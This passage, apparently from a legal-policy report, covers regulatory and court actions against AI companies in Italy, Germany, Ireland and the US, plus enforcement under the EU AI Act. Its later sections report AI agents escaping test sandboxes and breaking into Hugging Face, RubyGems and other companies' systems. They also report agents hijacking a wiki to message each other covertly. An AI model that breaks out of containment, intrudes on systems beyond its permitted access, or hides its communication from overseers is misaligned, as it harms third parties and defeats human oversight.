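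The Garante lifted the stop in June 2023 on conditions similar to those it had set for OpenAI. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million for the missing legal ground, an insufficient privacy notice and the lack of age checks. It found that the newer age check was still inadequate and ordered Luka to fix it. It also opened a separate inquiry into how the company trained its model.

Data protection law was well suited to protecting children, because the GDPR can require an age check that keeps them out. It was less useful for lonely adults, because the GDPR does not regulate how a companion app should speak to someone who has come to depend on it. A consumer authority might examine whether Luka exaggerated the app's emotional benefits or used users' attachment to it to sell subscriptions, but it would need evidence of those practices.

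### DeepSeek under both laws

The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its chatbot app worldwide in January 2025, and millions of people downloaded it within days. When Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked about its use of data, DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) ordered DeepSeek to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy, with no end date, while an inquiry continued.

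The Garante reasoned that DeepSeek was offering its service to people in Italy, which is enough for the GDPR to apply. The company had not appointed the EU representative the GDPR requires, and it stated in its privacy policy that it stored users' data in China, as the law firm Bird & Bird explains in *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*.

On 2 April AGCM opened its own case under Articles 20, 21 and 22 of the Italian Consumer Code, which ban unfair practices and misleading acts and omissions. AGCM alleged that DeepSeek did not properly warn users about "hallucinations", answers that contain false or invented information. DeepSeek's only warning was "for reference only", in English, even when people wrote in Italian. DeepSeek answered that no developer had found a way to eliminate such errors.

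DeepSeek, which had denied being subject to EU law, took part in this case and offered binding commitments. AGCM (2025) accepted them on 16 December 2025 and closed the case without finding a breach. DeepSeek had 90 days to put permanent warnings in Italian under the chat box and on the sign-up page, and to add a further warning to answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine. It also had to translate its terms into Italian and work on reducing errors in its answers. If DeepSeek breaks these commitments, AGCM can fine it between €10,000 and €10 million and, for repeated breaches, suspend its business for up to 30 days.

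If DeepSeek obeyed both the Garante and AGCM, it would translate its terms for people whose data it was not allowed to process. AGCM did not discuss the Garante's order in its decision, but its file contains conversations in Italian that it recorded with DeepSeek on 10 December 2025. They suggest that the chatbot was still answering people in Italy more than ten months after the block. An order to stop processing is hard to enforce against a company with no staff or property in Europe.

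The consumer route also worked against a European company. AGCM opened a similar case against the French developer Mistral in June 2025, and another against the Turkish company behind Nova AI, an app that gives access to several chatbots. It closed both after the companies made promises about warnings, according to AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on "hallucination" risks* (2026). Under the GDPR, the French authority would normally lead a cross-border case against Mistral. Consumer law has no such rule, so AGCM would have kept its DeepSeek case even if the company had opened an office in Dublin halfway through.

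AGCM did have to defend its power against AGCOM, the body that enforces the DSA in Italy, which argued that DeepSeek was in effect an AI search engine and therefore AGCOM's responsibility. AGCM replied that web search was an optional button, and that asking DeepSeek how it was feeling started a friendly chat, whereas Google would return links to a song. The European Commission weakened that reply in August 2026, eight months after AGCM's decision, when it designated ChatGPT as a search engine even though ChatGPT also does much besides searching.

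AGCM's second argument is stronger. The DSA leaves consumer law intact, and the Court of Justice held in 2018 that other EU rules override consumer law only where they impose incompatible obligations and leave the trader no room for manoeuvre. A duty to warn about false answers conflicts with neither the DSA nor the GDPR. AGCM could therefore act even if AGCOM classified DeepSeek correctly.

### How the remedies match the harm

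| Case | Harm alleged | Remedy | What the remedy left unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 (GDPR) | Unexplained training, false statements about people, no age check | Temporary stop, then nine conditions | False statements about people, and data already used in training |
| OpenAI, 2024 (GDPR) | Mainly the same failings at launch | €15 million fine and a media campaign | All of it, after the annulment |
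| Replika (GDPR) | Unsuitable replies to children and fragile people | Temporary stop, €5 million fine and an order to comply | The companion's effect on adults |
| DeepSeek (GDPR) | Data stored in China, no EU representative | Open-ended stop to processing | Apparent continued use in Italy |
| DeepSeek (consumer law) | Users who trust false answers | Promises to warn users and reduce errors | Errors that remain, and harm to people who are not users |

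Stopping data processing makes sense when the company should not have the data at all. It is a crude remedy for false answers because it removes correct ones too. Warnings cost little and may make users more careful, but users who see the same warning repeatedly may ignore it. Warnings also do nothing for a person the chatbot has defamed, who may never see them.

Deleting a person's data does not remove what a model learned from it, so deletion alone may not remedy unlawful training. In an opinion of December 2024, the European Data Protection Board accepted that an authority could order a company to erase an unlawfully used dataset or even the model itself. None of the authorities in the Italian cases ordered either. Erasing a model would hurt every customer who uses it, so an authority would need to show that a lesser measure, such as filtering outputs or retraining, was not enough.

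### Meta's AI training in Ireland and Cologne

Meta's plan to train its models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts went through the lead-authority system in the ordinary way. Meta told its lead authority, the Irish regulator, in March 2024 and planned to begin on 26 June. After the regulator and a German consumer association raised concerns, Meta postponed the training.

In September the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion on AI models, partly to get a common European position. The board adopted the opinion, which also discussed erasure, in December. Meta then revised its plan, and the Irish regulator collected comments from the other authorities and made further recommendations. Meta added a right to object and removed some identifying details from the data. The regulator did not prohibit the training, and it could start on 27 May 2025, about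 eleven months late. The regulator asked Meta to report in October 2025 on whether the safeguards worked.

Shortly before Meta began the training, the Hamburg data protection authority opened urgent proceedings, intending to ban the use of German users' data for at least three months (Taylor Wessing, 2025). It dropped the plan within days and left the matter to a joint assessment by the European authorities. A three-month ban in Germany would have had little effect on a model that Meta was also training on data from all the other countries.

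The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW went to court instead. The lead-authority system does not bind courts in the way it binds regulators, and German law lets qualified consumer groups sue over breaches of the GDPR and the DMA. On 12 May the association asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction, which the court refused on 23 May.

The court accepted legitimate interests as Meta's legal ground under the GDPR. It found that Meta had a legitimate aim, that training needed large amounts of data which nobody could reliably anonymise in full, and that no less intrusive method would work as well. It concluded that Meta's interests outweighed those of its users. The law firm Loschelder (2025) notes that the Irish regulator took the same view. The ruling covered only public posts by adults, because the association had left out people's conversations with Meta's AI.

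The association also invoked the DMA's ban on combining personal data from different services without consent, because Meta was putting Facebook and Instagram posts into one training set. The court held that "combining" means deliberately linking data about the same person, for example to build a profile. Meta was mixing partly de-identified fragments without matching them to individuals. The court noted that the DMA lets a user consent to the combination, which makes more sense if the rule concerns that user's own profile. It added that lawmakers had drafted the rule with the German competition authority's case about Facebook profiles in mind.

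The court acknowledged the opposing argument that the DMA is meant to stop gatekeepers from gaining an advantage by pooling data that rivals cannot match, and that a training set drawn from two huge social networks may give them that advantage. Some German scholars therefore treat creating such a set as combining data. The court answered that the DMA contains a closed list of duties, so conduct that conflicts with its purpose does not automatically breach it.

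This reading is reasonable but not settled. Because the proceedings were urgent, the court could not consult the European Commission or refer the question to the Court of Justice. The association also did not rely on the neighbouring rule against using data from one service in another, which may suit AI training better because it does not depend on the word "combining". The court did conclude that the GDPR and the DMA apply side by side, so a gatekeeper that complies with one still has to comply with the other.

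### Google and the right to take data elsewhere

AGCM has also used competition law to make a data protection right more effective. Hoda, an Italian company, runs an app that lets people gather their personal data from other companies and earn money from it. Under the GDPR's portability right, people can have their data sent directly to another company, but only "where technically feasible". Google offered a tool for downloading data, which Hoda complained was too cumbersome for its customers.

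In July 2022 AGCM opened a case under Article 102 on the theory that Google was making data portability difficult and so holding back companies that could compete with it in using data. Because the suspected breach was an abuse of dominance, AGCM did not have to find that Google had violated the GDPR. It closed the case in July 2023 after Google made binding commitments. Setari and Siragusa describe the main one, which was early access to an interface that sends certain data directly to another service when the user authorises it. The interface covered both data that users had provided and data they had generated by using Google's services.

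A data protection authority could have ordered Google to respect the right to data portability, but Google might have answered that direct transfer was not technically feasible. AGCM, Italy's competition authority, got a working interface. Google was already developing it to comply with the DMA's stronger portability duty and launched the full version in March 2024, so the Italian case brought forward a change that was coming anyway.

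AGCM has since used consumer law on a related question, how Google asked users to consent to linking their data across its services. The DMA requires Google to offer users this choice, and Google had designed the consent screen to comply with it. Google promised AGCM that it would explain the request more clearly. Although AGCM was not enforcing the DMA, Wolters Kluwer's *The Roman Holiday of Denial of Access* discusses its intervention as a challenge to the European Commission's central role under that law.

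The portability case would be harder to repeat against the maker of a standalone chatbot, because an authority would first have to show that the company was dominant. Without such a case, someone who wants to move years of conversations from one assistant to another depends on the first company's view of what is technically feasible.

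## Consumer-protection suits and federal pre-emption in the United States

In Europe, consumer law is one of several instruments an authority can use when a chatbot misleads or harms people. US authorities rely on it much more, because Congress has not passed a general AI statute. By mid-November 2026 at least ten states had sued OpenAI, all relying at least partly on laws against unfair or deceptive business practices. The federal government has argued that its own consumer-protection statute pre-empts, or overrides, some state AI laws.

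### Deception and unfairness

Section 5 of the FTC Act has separate tests for deception and unfairness. A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. If a company advertises its chatbot as a health adviser without mentioning how often it gets doses wrong, the advertisement may be deceptive even if everything in it is true.

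The FTC can challenge a practice as unfair even if the company made no misleading claim. It must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh the harm. If a companion app encourages a depressed teenager to hurt himself, the injury is plainly substantial, and a teenager can hardly avoid a danger that nobody has explained. Weighing the harm against the benefits is harder, because the company will point to all the people who enjoy the app. The FTC would do better to ask whether a safer version would have kept most of that benefit.

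Some state statutes cover more conduct than Section 5 of the FTC Act. Florida's courts have described an unfair practice as one that offends public policy and is "immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious to consumers". The federal test, which Congress wrote into the Act in 1994, does not include immorality. Florida's courts have also used the federal test, and the state pleads both tests against OpenAI.

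### The FTC's limited power to obtain money

A first breach of Section 5 normally carries no fine, so for decades the FTC used a provision that authorises injunctions to ask federal courts to make firms return their gains. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the provision lets courts order firms to stop conduct but not to pay money. A lower court had ordered the payday lender in that case to pay about $1.3 billion.

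The FTC's remaining route to refunds is slow because it must first win an administrative order and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the practice was dishonest or fraudulent. It can seek penalties immediately only if the firm broke a specific rule or statute that carries them. For chatbots, the most useful of these laws is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires a parent's consent before a company knowingly collects data from a child under 13. Companies can agree to pay more in a settlement, but they negotiate knowing how little the FTC could win in court.

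A state attorney general is often in a stronger position than the FTC. In Florida, a court can impose up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, even in a first case against a company. Florida says that tens of thousands of children under 13 in the state use ChatGPT. If a court counted one wilful violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $200 million. Under Section 5 alone, the FTC could not obtain a civil penalty for the same conduct until the company broke an order.

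### Orders to delete models

Partly because monetary remedies were hard to get, the FTC began making firms delete models built from wrongly obtained data. It first did this in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that had harvested Facebook profiles. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo-storage app, to delete face-recognition models trained on users' pictures. In 2022 the company behind Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children, had to destroy algorithms built on data collected without parents' consent. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to do the same with a face-recognition system that had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

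An order to delete a model takes away what the firm gained, which a fine often fails to do. But most firms under these orders had settled, so courts have hardly tested the remedy, and the models were narrow. Deleting a general-purpose model would raise the same objection as in Europe, that it would hurt every customer.

The FTC's more recent AI cases have mostly concerned exaggerated advertising. DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 and accepted an order in January 2025 over claims about what its service could do. In September 2025 the FTC also required seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they protect children who use companion chatbots, as part of a study that did not accuse them of wrongdoing. In December 2025 it cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews, partly because it thought the order burdened AI innovation.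 According to Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, the FTC has now shifted its attention from companies' claims about their products to the objectives companies build into those products.

### Florida's suit against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI sold ChatGPT as safe and reliable although it knew that the chatbot gave false and dangerous answers. It also alleges that ChatGPT encouraged suicides, helped mass shooters, and drew teenagers into compulsive use. The state is also suing Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whom it accuses of releasing the model GPT-4o without enough safety review.

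Florida makes ten claims, which need different evidence.

| Claim | What Florida has to show |
|---|---|
| Deception | Statements or omissions likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, such as a post claiming that ChatGPT keeps teenagers "safe by default" |
| Unfairness | A practice that fails the older or the newer test, such as offering the chatbot to children without age checks |
| Unconscionable practices | Consumers had no meaningful choice, and the terms unreasonably favoured OpenAI |
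| Unfair use of children's data | Practices that break COPPA, which Florida treats as unfair under its own law |
| Negligence and gross negligence (two claims) | Lack of care that caused harm in the state; for the more serious claim, conscious disregard of the danger |
| Defective design and failure to warn (two claims) | ChatGPT is a product, and it was less safe than ordinary users would expect or lacked adequate warnings |
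| Fraudulent misrepresentation | OpenAI knew or should have known that its safety claims were false, and consumers relied on them |
| Public nuisance | Harm to the health or peace of the community as a whole |

The consumer-law claims are the easiest to prove because the state does not have to trace a particular death to a particular conversation. For negligence and defective design, it must show that ChatGPT caused harm and persuade the court that a chatbot is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims against the companion app Character.AI to go ahead, but that was an early ruling in a private case that later settled.

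Florida is seeking an order against further misrepresentation, a ban on collecting young children's data without parental consent, civil penalties, and damages, possibly including punitive damages. It says it is bringing no federal claim, although it relies on COPPA to show what counts as unfair. State attorneys general may sue under COPPA, but only in federal court, where the FTC can join the case. Using state law lets Florida keep the case in its own courts.

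OpenAI could object that COPPA pre-empts this use of state law, since the Act bars states from imposing inconsistent liability. In 2022 a federal appeals court in California rejected that objection in a case against Google, holding that a state claim for the same conduct is consistent with the federal duty. Florida's courts do not have to follow the ruling, but its reasoning is straightforward.

### From a joint inquiry to separate suits

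Less than two weeks after Florida sued, a coalition of state attorneys general asked OpenAI for documents about its activities. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general*). A document request does not accuse a company of breaking the law, and a joint request saves each office from repeating the same work.

On 14 October, eight states sued separately in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Florida's suit brought the total to nine. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states all allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust it and use it for longer. They say the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice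 and sometimes encouraged users to harm themselves or others, while OpenAI misled consumers about these risks.

All eight states suing OpenAI brought claims under their own consumer-protection laws, according to the Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026). In Arizona, Attorney General Kris Mayes accused OpenAI of deceptive practices and of putting minors at risk, as Filips (2026) reported in *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*. The states are seeking civil penalties, damages, and court orders requiring changes to ChatGPT and stronger protection for users.

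OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take breaks, and that no system could be perfect. It wanted states to set policy for the whole industry rather than for one company. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) gives the statement at length and adds that OpenAI had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. These measures may persuade a judge that a sweeping order is unnecessary. They are a weaker answer to the claims about adults and to the deception claims, which depend on what OpenAI told people before it made the changes.

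Some of the states also ask the courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. This demand fits consumer law poorly, because a judge can normally order a firm to stop a violation and prevent it from recurring, but a model that OpenAI has not sold has not misled any customer. Requiring warnings, age checks and changes to how ChatGPT talks to users would address the alleged conduct much more directly.

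The consumer-protection approach that the states are using against OpenAI had already won $942 million from Meta, which had also agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety, Newsroom America reports (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). In the social-media cases, the states attacked how Meta designed and described its services, which helped them avoid the federal law that protects websites from liability for what users post. A chatbot writes its own answers, so OpenAI will find it harder to claim that protection.

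The coalition against OpenAI is smaller than the one against Meta, whose 2023 litigation was joined by 42 attorneys general from both parties. All the attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October are Republicans except Mayes of Arizona. Because the suits are separate, OpenAI may also have to defend the same design in nine state courts and could receive conflicting orders about it.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

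California's case concerns what OpenAI did while testing its models, not what ChatGPT told its users. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model in what it thought was an isolated environment. The models reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. In August a group of attorneys general wrote to Altman that OpenAI may have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes, according to City & State PA (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued it on 16 November.

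The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The state alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from its models for testing, missed signs that agents had already escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI has told the office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. California argues that the company nevertheless assured the public that it tested models in secure conditions and monitored them constantly.

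Barmann (2026) reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that OpenAI said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. OpenAI also said that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If other laboratories had similar incidents, that may show that the problem is hard to solve, but OpenAI's assurances could still be false.

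California relies on public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To prove fraud under that law, the state need only show that the company's statements were likely to deceive the public. OpenAI's descriptions of its testing would be good evidence if they were wrong. The state may have more trouble showing that consumers cared, since most people do not choose a chatbot based on how its maker runs experiments. Hugging Face, the most obvious victim, was harmed by the attack itself, not by anything OpenAI told its customers.

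Public nuisance fills that gap because it concerns a danger to the community and does not require a misled buyer. California argues that any service that depends on a computer or the internet could be at risk from the next escape. Courts have disagreed about how broadly nuisance law applies. In 2017, a California appeals court largely upheld an order requiring paint companies to pay to clean up lead paint in homes. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against the drugmaker Johnson & Johnson, ruling that nuisance law did not cover the sale of lawful opioids. OpenAI will probably argue that the attack wronged one company, not the public, and California's best answer is the record of 80 other incidents.

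### California's choice of general law over its AI statute

The complaint's title page cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's section on public nuisance. California has therefore not sued directly under SB 53, its law on frontier models, although Bonta can enforce it. The state could still use SB 53 indirectly, because a company that breaks almost any other law also commits an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

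Remedies may be one reason California pleaded other laws instead of SB 53. That law sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation but does not itself authorize courts to order a company to change how it tests its models. Under the laws California pleaded, a court can order OpenAI to stop risky tests or remove the danger they create. These laws set a much lower maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation, and the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. OpenAI would owe at most $200,000 if the court counted 80 incidents, but up to $2.5 billion if it counted a million misled Californians. California courts have often counted by victim, but they also adjust the total to fit the case.

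Under the broad laws, the state also doesn't have to argue about whether the Hugging Face attack meets SB 53's definition of a reportable incident. Other states can copy the suit more easily, because most have similar consumer and nuisance laws but no frontier AI statute. OpenAI also has a weaker argument for federal pre-emption, since the administration's campaign is aimed at laws written for AI, and the Unfair Competition Law applies to businesses generally.

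The drawback of suing under general law is that a judgment would bind only OpenAI, while SB 53 sets duties for every large developer. A ruling under SB 53 would have clarified those duties for other companies, such as Anthropic, which has also disclosed that its models broke into outside systems during tests. Until a court issues such a ruling, these companies will have to guess what the statute requires.

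### The FTC's theory of undisclosed steering

On 1 July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 had told the FTC to issue a statement explaining when Section 5 overrides state laws that make developers alter "truthful outputs".

The FTC argues that AI companies lead users to expect, through open or implied promises, that their systems will try to do what the user asks as accurately as the technology allows. A company that secretly steers answers towards another objective may therefore deceive its users. The FTC gives the example of a company that trains its model to distort factual answers in order to correct what the company sees as historical injustices.

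An ordinary false answer caused by the limits of the technology is not a breach under this theory, although a company may break the law by misstating how often such errors occur. A company can also avoid liability by disclosing its aims, but a sentence in the terms of service may not be enough if the marketing gives a different impression. *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, warns that businesses that adapt someone else's model could also face cases, even though they control little of its behaviour.

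The FTC adds that a company cannot excuse a deception by saying that a state law led it to alter its outputs. This part of the proposal is more conventional, because state law cannot permit anyone to break a federal statute. The argument matters only if the altered output deceives someone.

### The Colorado example

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before most of it had taken effect. The first version required AI companies to guard against outputs with a disparate impact, meaning outputs that disadvantage one group even if nobody intended that. According to the executive order, the law might "force AI models to produce false results". The proposal still uses Colorado as its main example. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, stresses that the state had already repealed the original rules. The FTC replies that the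 new version may still make developers liable for discrimination by their customers.

A hypothetical hiring tool shows how the theory would work. An employer asks the tool to choose 100 people to interview from 500 men and 500 women. The tool gives a lot of weight to unbroken employment, which counts against people who have taken time off to raise children, and it picks 64 men and 36 women. The selection rates are 12.8% for men and 7.2% for women, so women are selected at 56% of the rate for men. American hiring guidelines treat a ratio below 80% as a warning sign. The developer, worried about liability in Colorado, reduces the weight on unbroken employment. The tool now picks 55 men and 45 women, which changes the rates to 11% and 9% and raises the ratio to 82%.

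Nine interviews went to different people. Under the FTC's theory, the developer may have deceived the employer, who expected a list of the best candidates but received one the developer had adjusted to reduce its own legal risk.

The theory depends partly on whether unbroken employment predicts job performance, which the example leaves open. If it does not, the change made the list more accurate, and the developer has distorted nothing. If it does, the developer could tell employers that it limits the weight of career gaps to reduce the risk of discrimination. Employers could then choose another tool, and the developer would have followed both laws. A developer would match the FTC's description only if it made the list worse and hid the reason, and Colorado's law does not require anyone to hide it.

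### Whether Section 5 overrides state AI laws

The FTC accepts that the FTC Act does not expressly pre-empt state law, so it has to argue that pre-emption is implied. A court will find implied pre-emption when a company cannot obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs what Congress wanted to achieve.

Impossibility pre-emption is hard to establish. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court let a patient sue a drugmaker over an inadequate warning because the company could have strengthened its label without breaking federal law. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Court barred similar claims against makers of generic drugs because federal law did not let them change their labels on their own. A developer covered by Colorado's law seems much closer to the drugmaker in *Wyeth*, because it can add a disclosure. Arnold & Porter notes that even if a state may not require a company to deceive,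 rules on transparency, risk management and discrimination can arguably coexist with honest disclosure.

The FTC has a better chance with the obstacle argument. It could argue that state liability pushes developers to make many small adjustments that they cannot usefully describe to users. That may be true of large models, because developers cannot always predict how training will change a model's answers. But Section 5 has existed alongside state consumer and discrimination laws for decades, and a court would want evidence that Congress meant Section 5 to displace them.

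The pre-emption claim is also weak because the Constitution makes federal laws supreme, and a policy statement is not a law but an announcement of how an agency intends to use its powers. In *Wyeth* the Court refused to defer to the federal drug regulator's opinion that its approval of a label pre-empted state claims, and in *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020) it held that the enforcement priorities of federal officials do not pre-empt state law. The FTC could issue a binding rule instead, but its procedure for consumer-protection rules is slow, and it would have to defend the rule in court.

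The proposal is also apparently not final. The comment period closed on 31 July, and public debate since then has still been about the draft. Even a final statement would change little for a state attorney general until a company used it as a defence and a judge accepted it. It may affect companies more, because a cautious developer might not adjust its model to reduce discrimination for fear of becoming the FTC's test case.

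### The First Amendment objection

AI companies will probably argue that the First Amendment protects their choices about how a model answers as editorial judgment. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social network's choices about which posts to show as expression, though it left open how far this covers choices made by algorithms. The companies could also argue that terms such as "accuracy" and "ideological" are too vague to enforce, and that the government may not force them to describe their products in its words.

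The FTC would argue that it is only policing misleading commercial statements, which the Constitution does not protect. This argument is strong if a company advertised that it never adjusted answers for political reasons and its training instructions showed that it did, because the FTC could prove deception without taking a side on any political question. The argument is weaker if the FTC infers such a promise from ordinary marketing and then decides which answer on a disputed subject was accurate.

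The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, worries mainly that the FTC's AI policy proposal would make the government "the arbiter of truth". Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, argue that the government may not take on this role. They want the FTC to withdraw the proposal and go back to protecting consumers.

### Support and opposition

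The administration's case is partly ideological and partly practical. Developers usually sell one model nationwide, so a state that makes them change the model's answers affects people in the other 49. Supporters think a national agency should decide what counts as honest AI, and some companies would welcome a federal argument against differing state rules. Users also have an interest, since they cannot inspect a model to see what its maker has trained it to favour.

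Critics on the left say a consumer-protection law is being used against protections from discrimination. A rule that guarantees employers an unadjusted list does nothing for an applicant rejected by a biased tool. Conservatives object instead that federal officials are taking power from the states. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said in December 2025 that an executive order could not pre-empt state legislation, although Congress could. Six months later the Associated Press's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning.

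Free-market critics can also point to the FTC's history. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) compares the proposal with the agency's 1978 attempt to limit television advertising of sugary food to children. The Washington Post mocked the 1978 plan as the work of a "great national nanny", and Congress cut back the FTC's powers. Stretching consumer-protection powers to cover political bias may provoke the same reaction, and a later FTC with other politics could use the same theory against different AI answers.

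### The Justice Department's part

The executive order also told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In August 2026 the department supported Elon Musk's company xAI in its suit to block Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" tools (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). It filed a statement of interest, which lets the federal government give its view in someone else's case (Raw Story, 2026, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*). It is unclear whether the department has itself sued a state over an AI law.

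Supporting a company is cheaper than suing, and xAI has an obvious interest in the result. But the case was an awkward choice, because the European Union has since banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, and few voters in either party are likely to defend such systems.

Congress could settle much of the dispute by writing an express pre-emption clause. Barmann notes that a comprehensive AI bill was still pending in November 2026, although OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. A clause that displaced only state laws regulating AI development could override Colorado's statute and SB 53 while allowing the suits against OpenAI to continue. A clause that covered any state claim arising from an AI system's outputs could stop most of those suits, leaving the FTC to act under a statute that rarely allows it to fine a company for a first breach.

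## Using the EU AI Act against dangerous model behaviour

California had to fit the attack on Hugging Face into nuisance law and a statute on unfair business practices. The European Commission has the EU AI Act, which deals directly with dangerous models. But lawmakers designed the Act around products on the market, and OpenAI and Anthropic were testing the models that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026.

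### What Article 55 requires

Article 55 places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. These are models capable enough to threaten, for example, public health or security on a large scale. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 basic calculations. The European Commission has confirmed in guidance that the rules for models and systems also apply to AI agents.

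The provider must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development. It must report serious incidents and possible remedies to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" (the Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). It must also protect the model and the equipment it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

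The duty to reduce risk fits a model's escape from a test environment better than the cybersecurity duty does, because a company that cannot keep a model inside a test has left a serious risk in place. The cybersecurity duty mainly concerns outsiders who attack or steal a model.

Article 55 gives little detail, so many developers follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document they can use to show compliance. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) lists some of their commitments, such as reassessing risks after a serious incident and adding safeguards when risks are no longer acceptable.

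### The Commission's powers since August 2026

These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate breaches, order changes or impose fines until 2 August 2026, as Tech Policy Press explained.

The Commission would normally begin by demanding documents and information. If the answers do not show whether the provider has complied, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The provider must then give access to the model, including its source code if necessary. The Commission can then demand that the provider comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

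Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is higher for companies with turnover above €500 million, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission can also fine a provider that gives misleading answers to information requests or refuses access.

The powers began on 2 August, after the incidents the Commission is asking about, which may limit the fines. The EU Charter forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time of an offence, so a company could argue that no fine was available in July. That objection would be much weaker against a failure that continued after 2 August, such as an inadequate risk assessment that nobody corrected.

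Staffing may be a bigger constraint. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people. Agence Europe had earlier reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise.

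### The break-ins of 2026

In May, some of OpenAI's systems got into RubyGems, a site where programmers share code. Its operator stopped new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files. OpenAI confirmed its role only in September. It said the systems had used the site to reach the internet for "harmless tasks", according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026).

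In the same spring, OpenAI agents took over a disused German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, in about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reported that the company called it a case of misalignment, meaning the agents had pursued something their developer did not intend.

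The attack on Hugging Face followed in July, during a test of hacking skills. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it never released.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. OpenAI's models, by contrast, had broken out of a closed environment. In September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had also entered three companies' systems during a test.

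### The Commission's inquiry

On 31 July, senior Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission of the incidents before disclosing them publicly. One official did not rule out a more formal follow-up, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems*.

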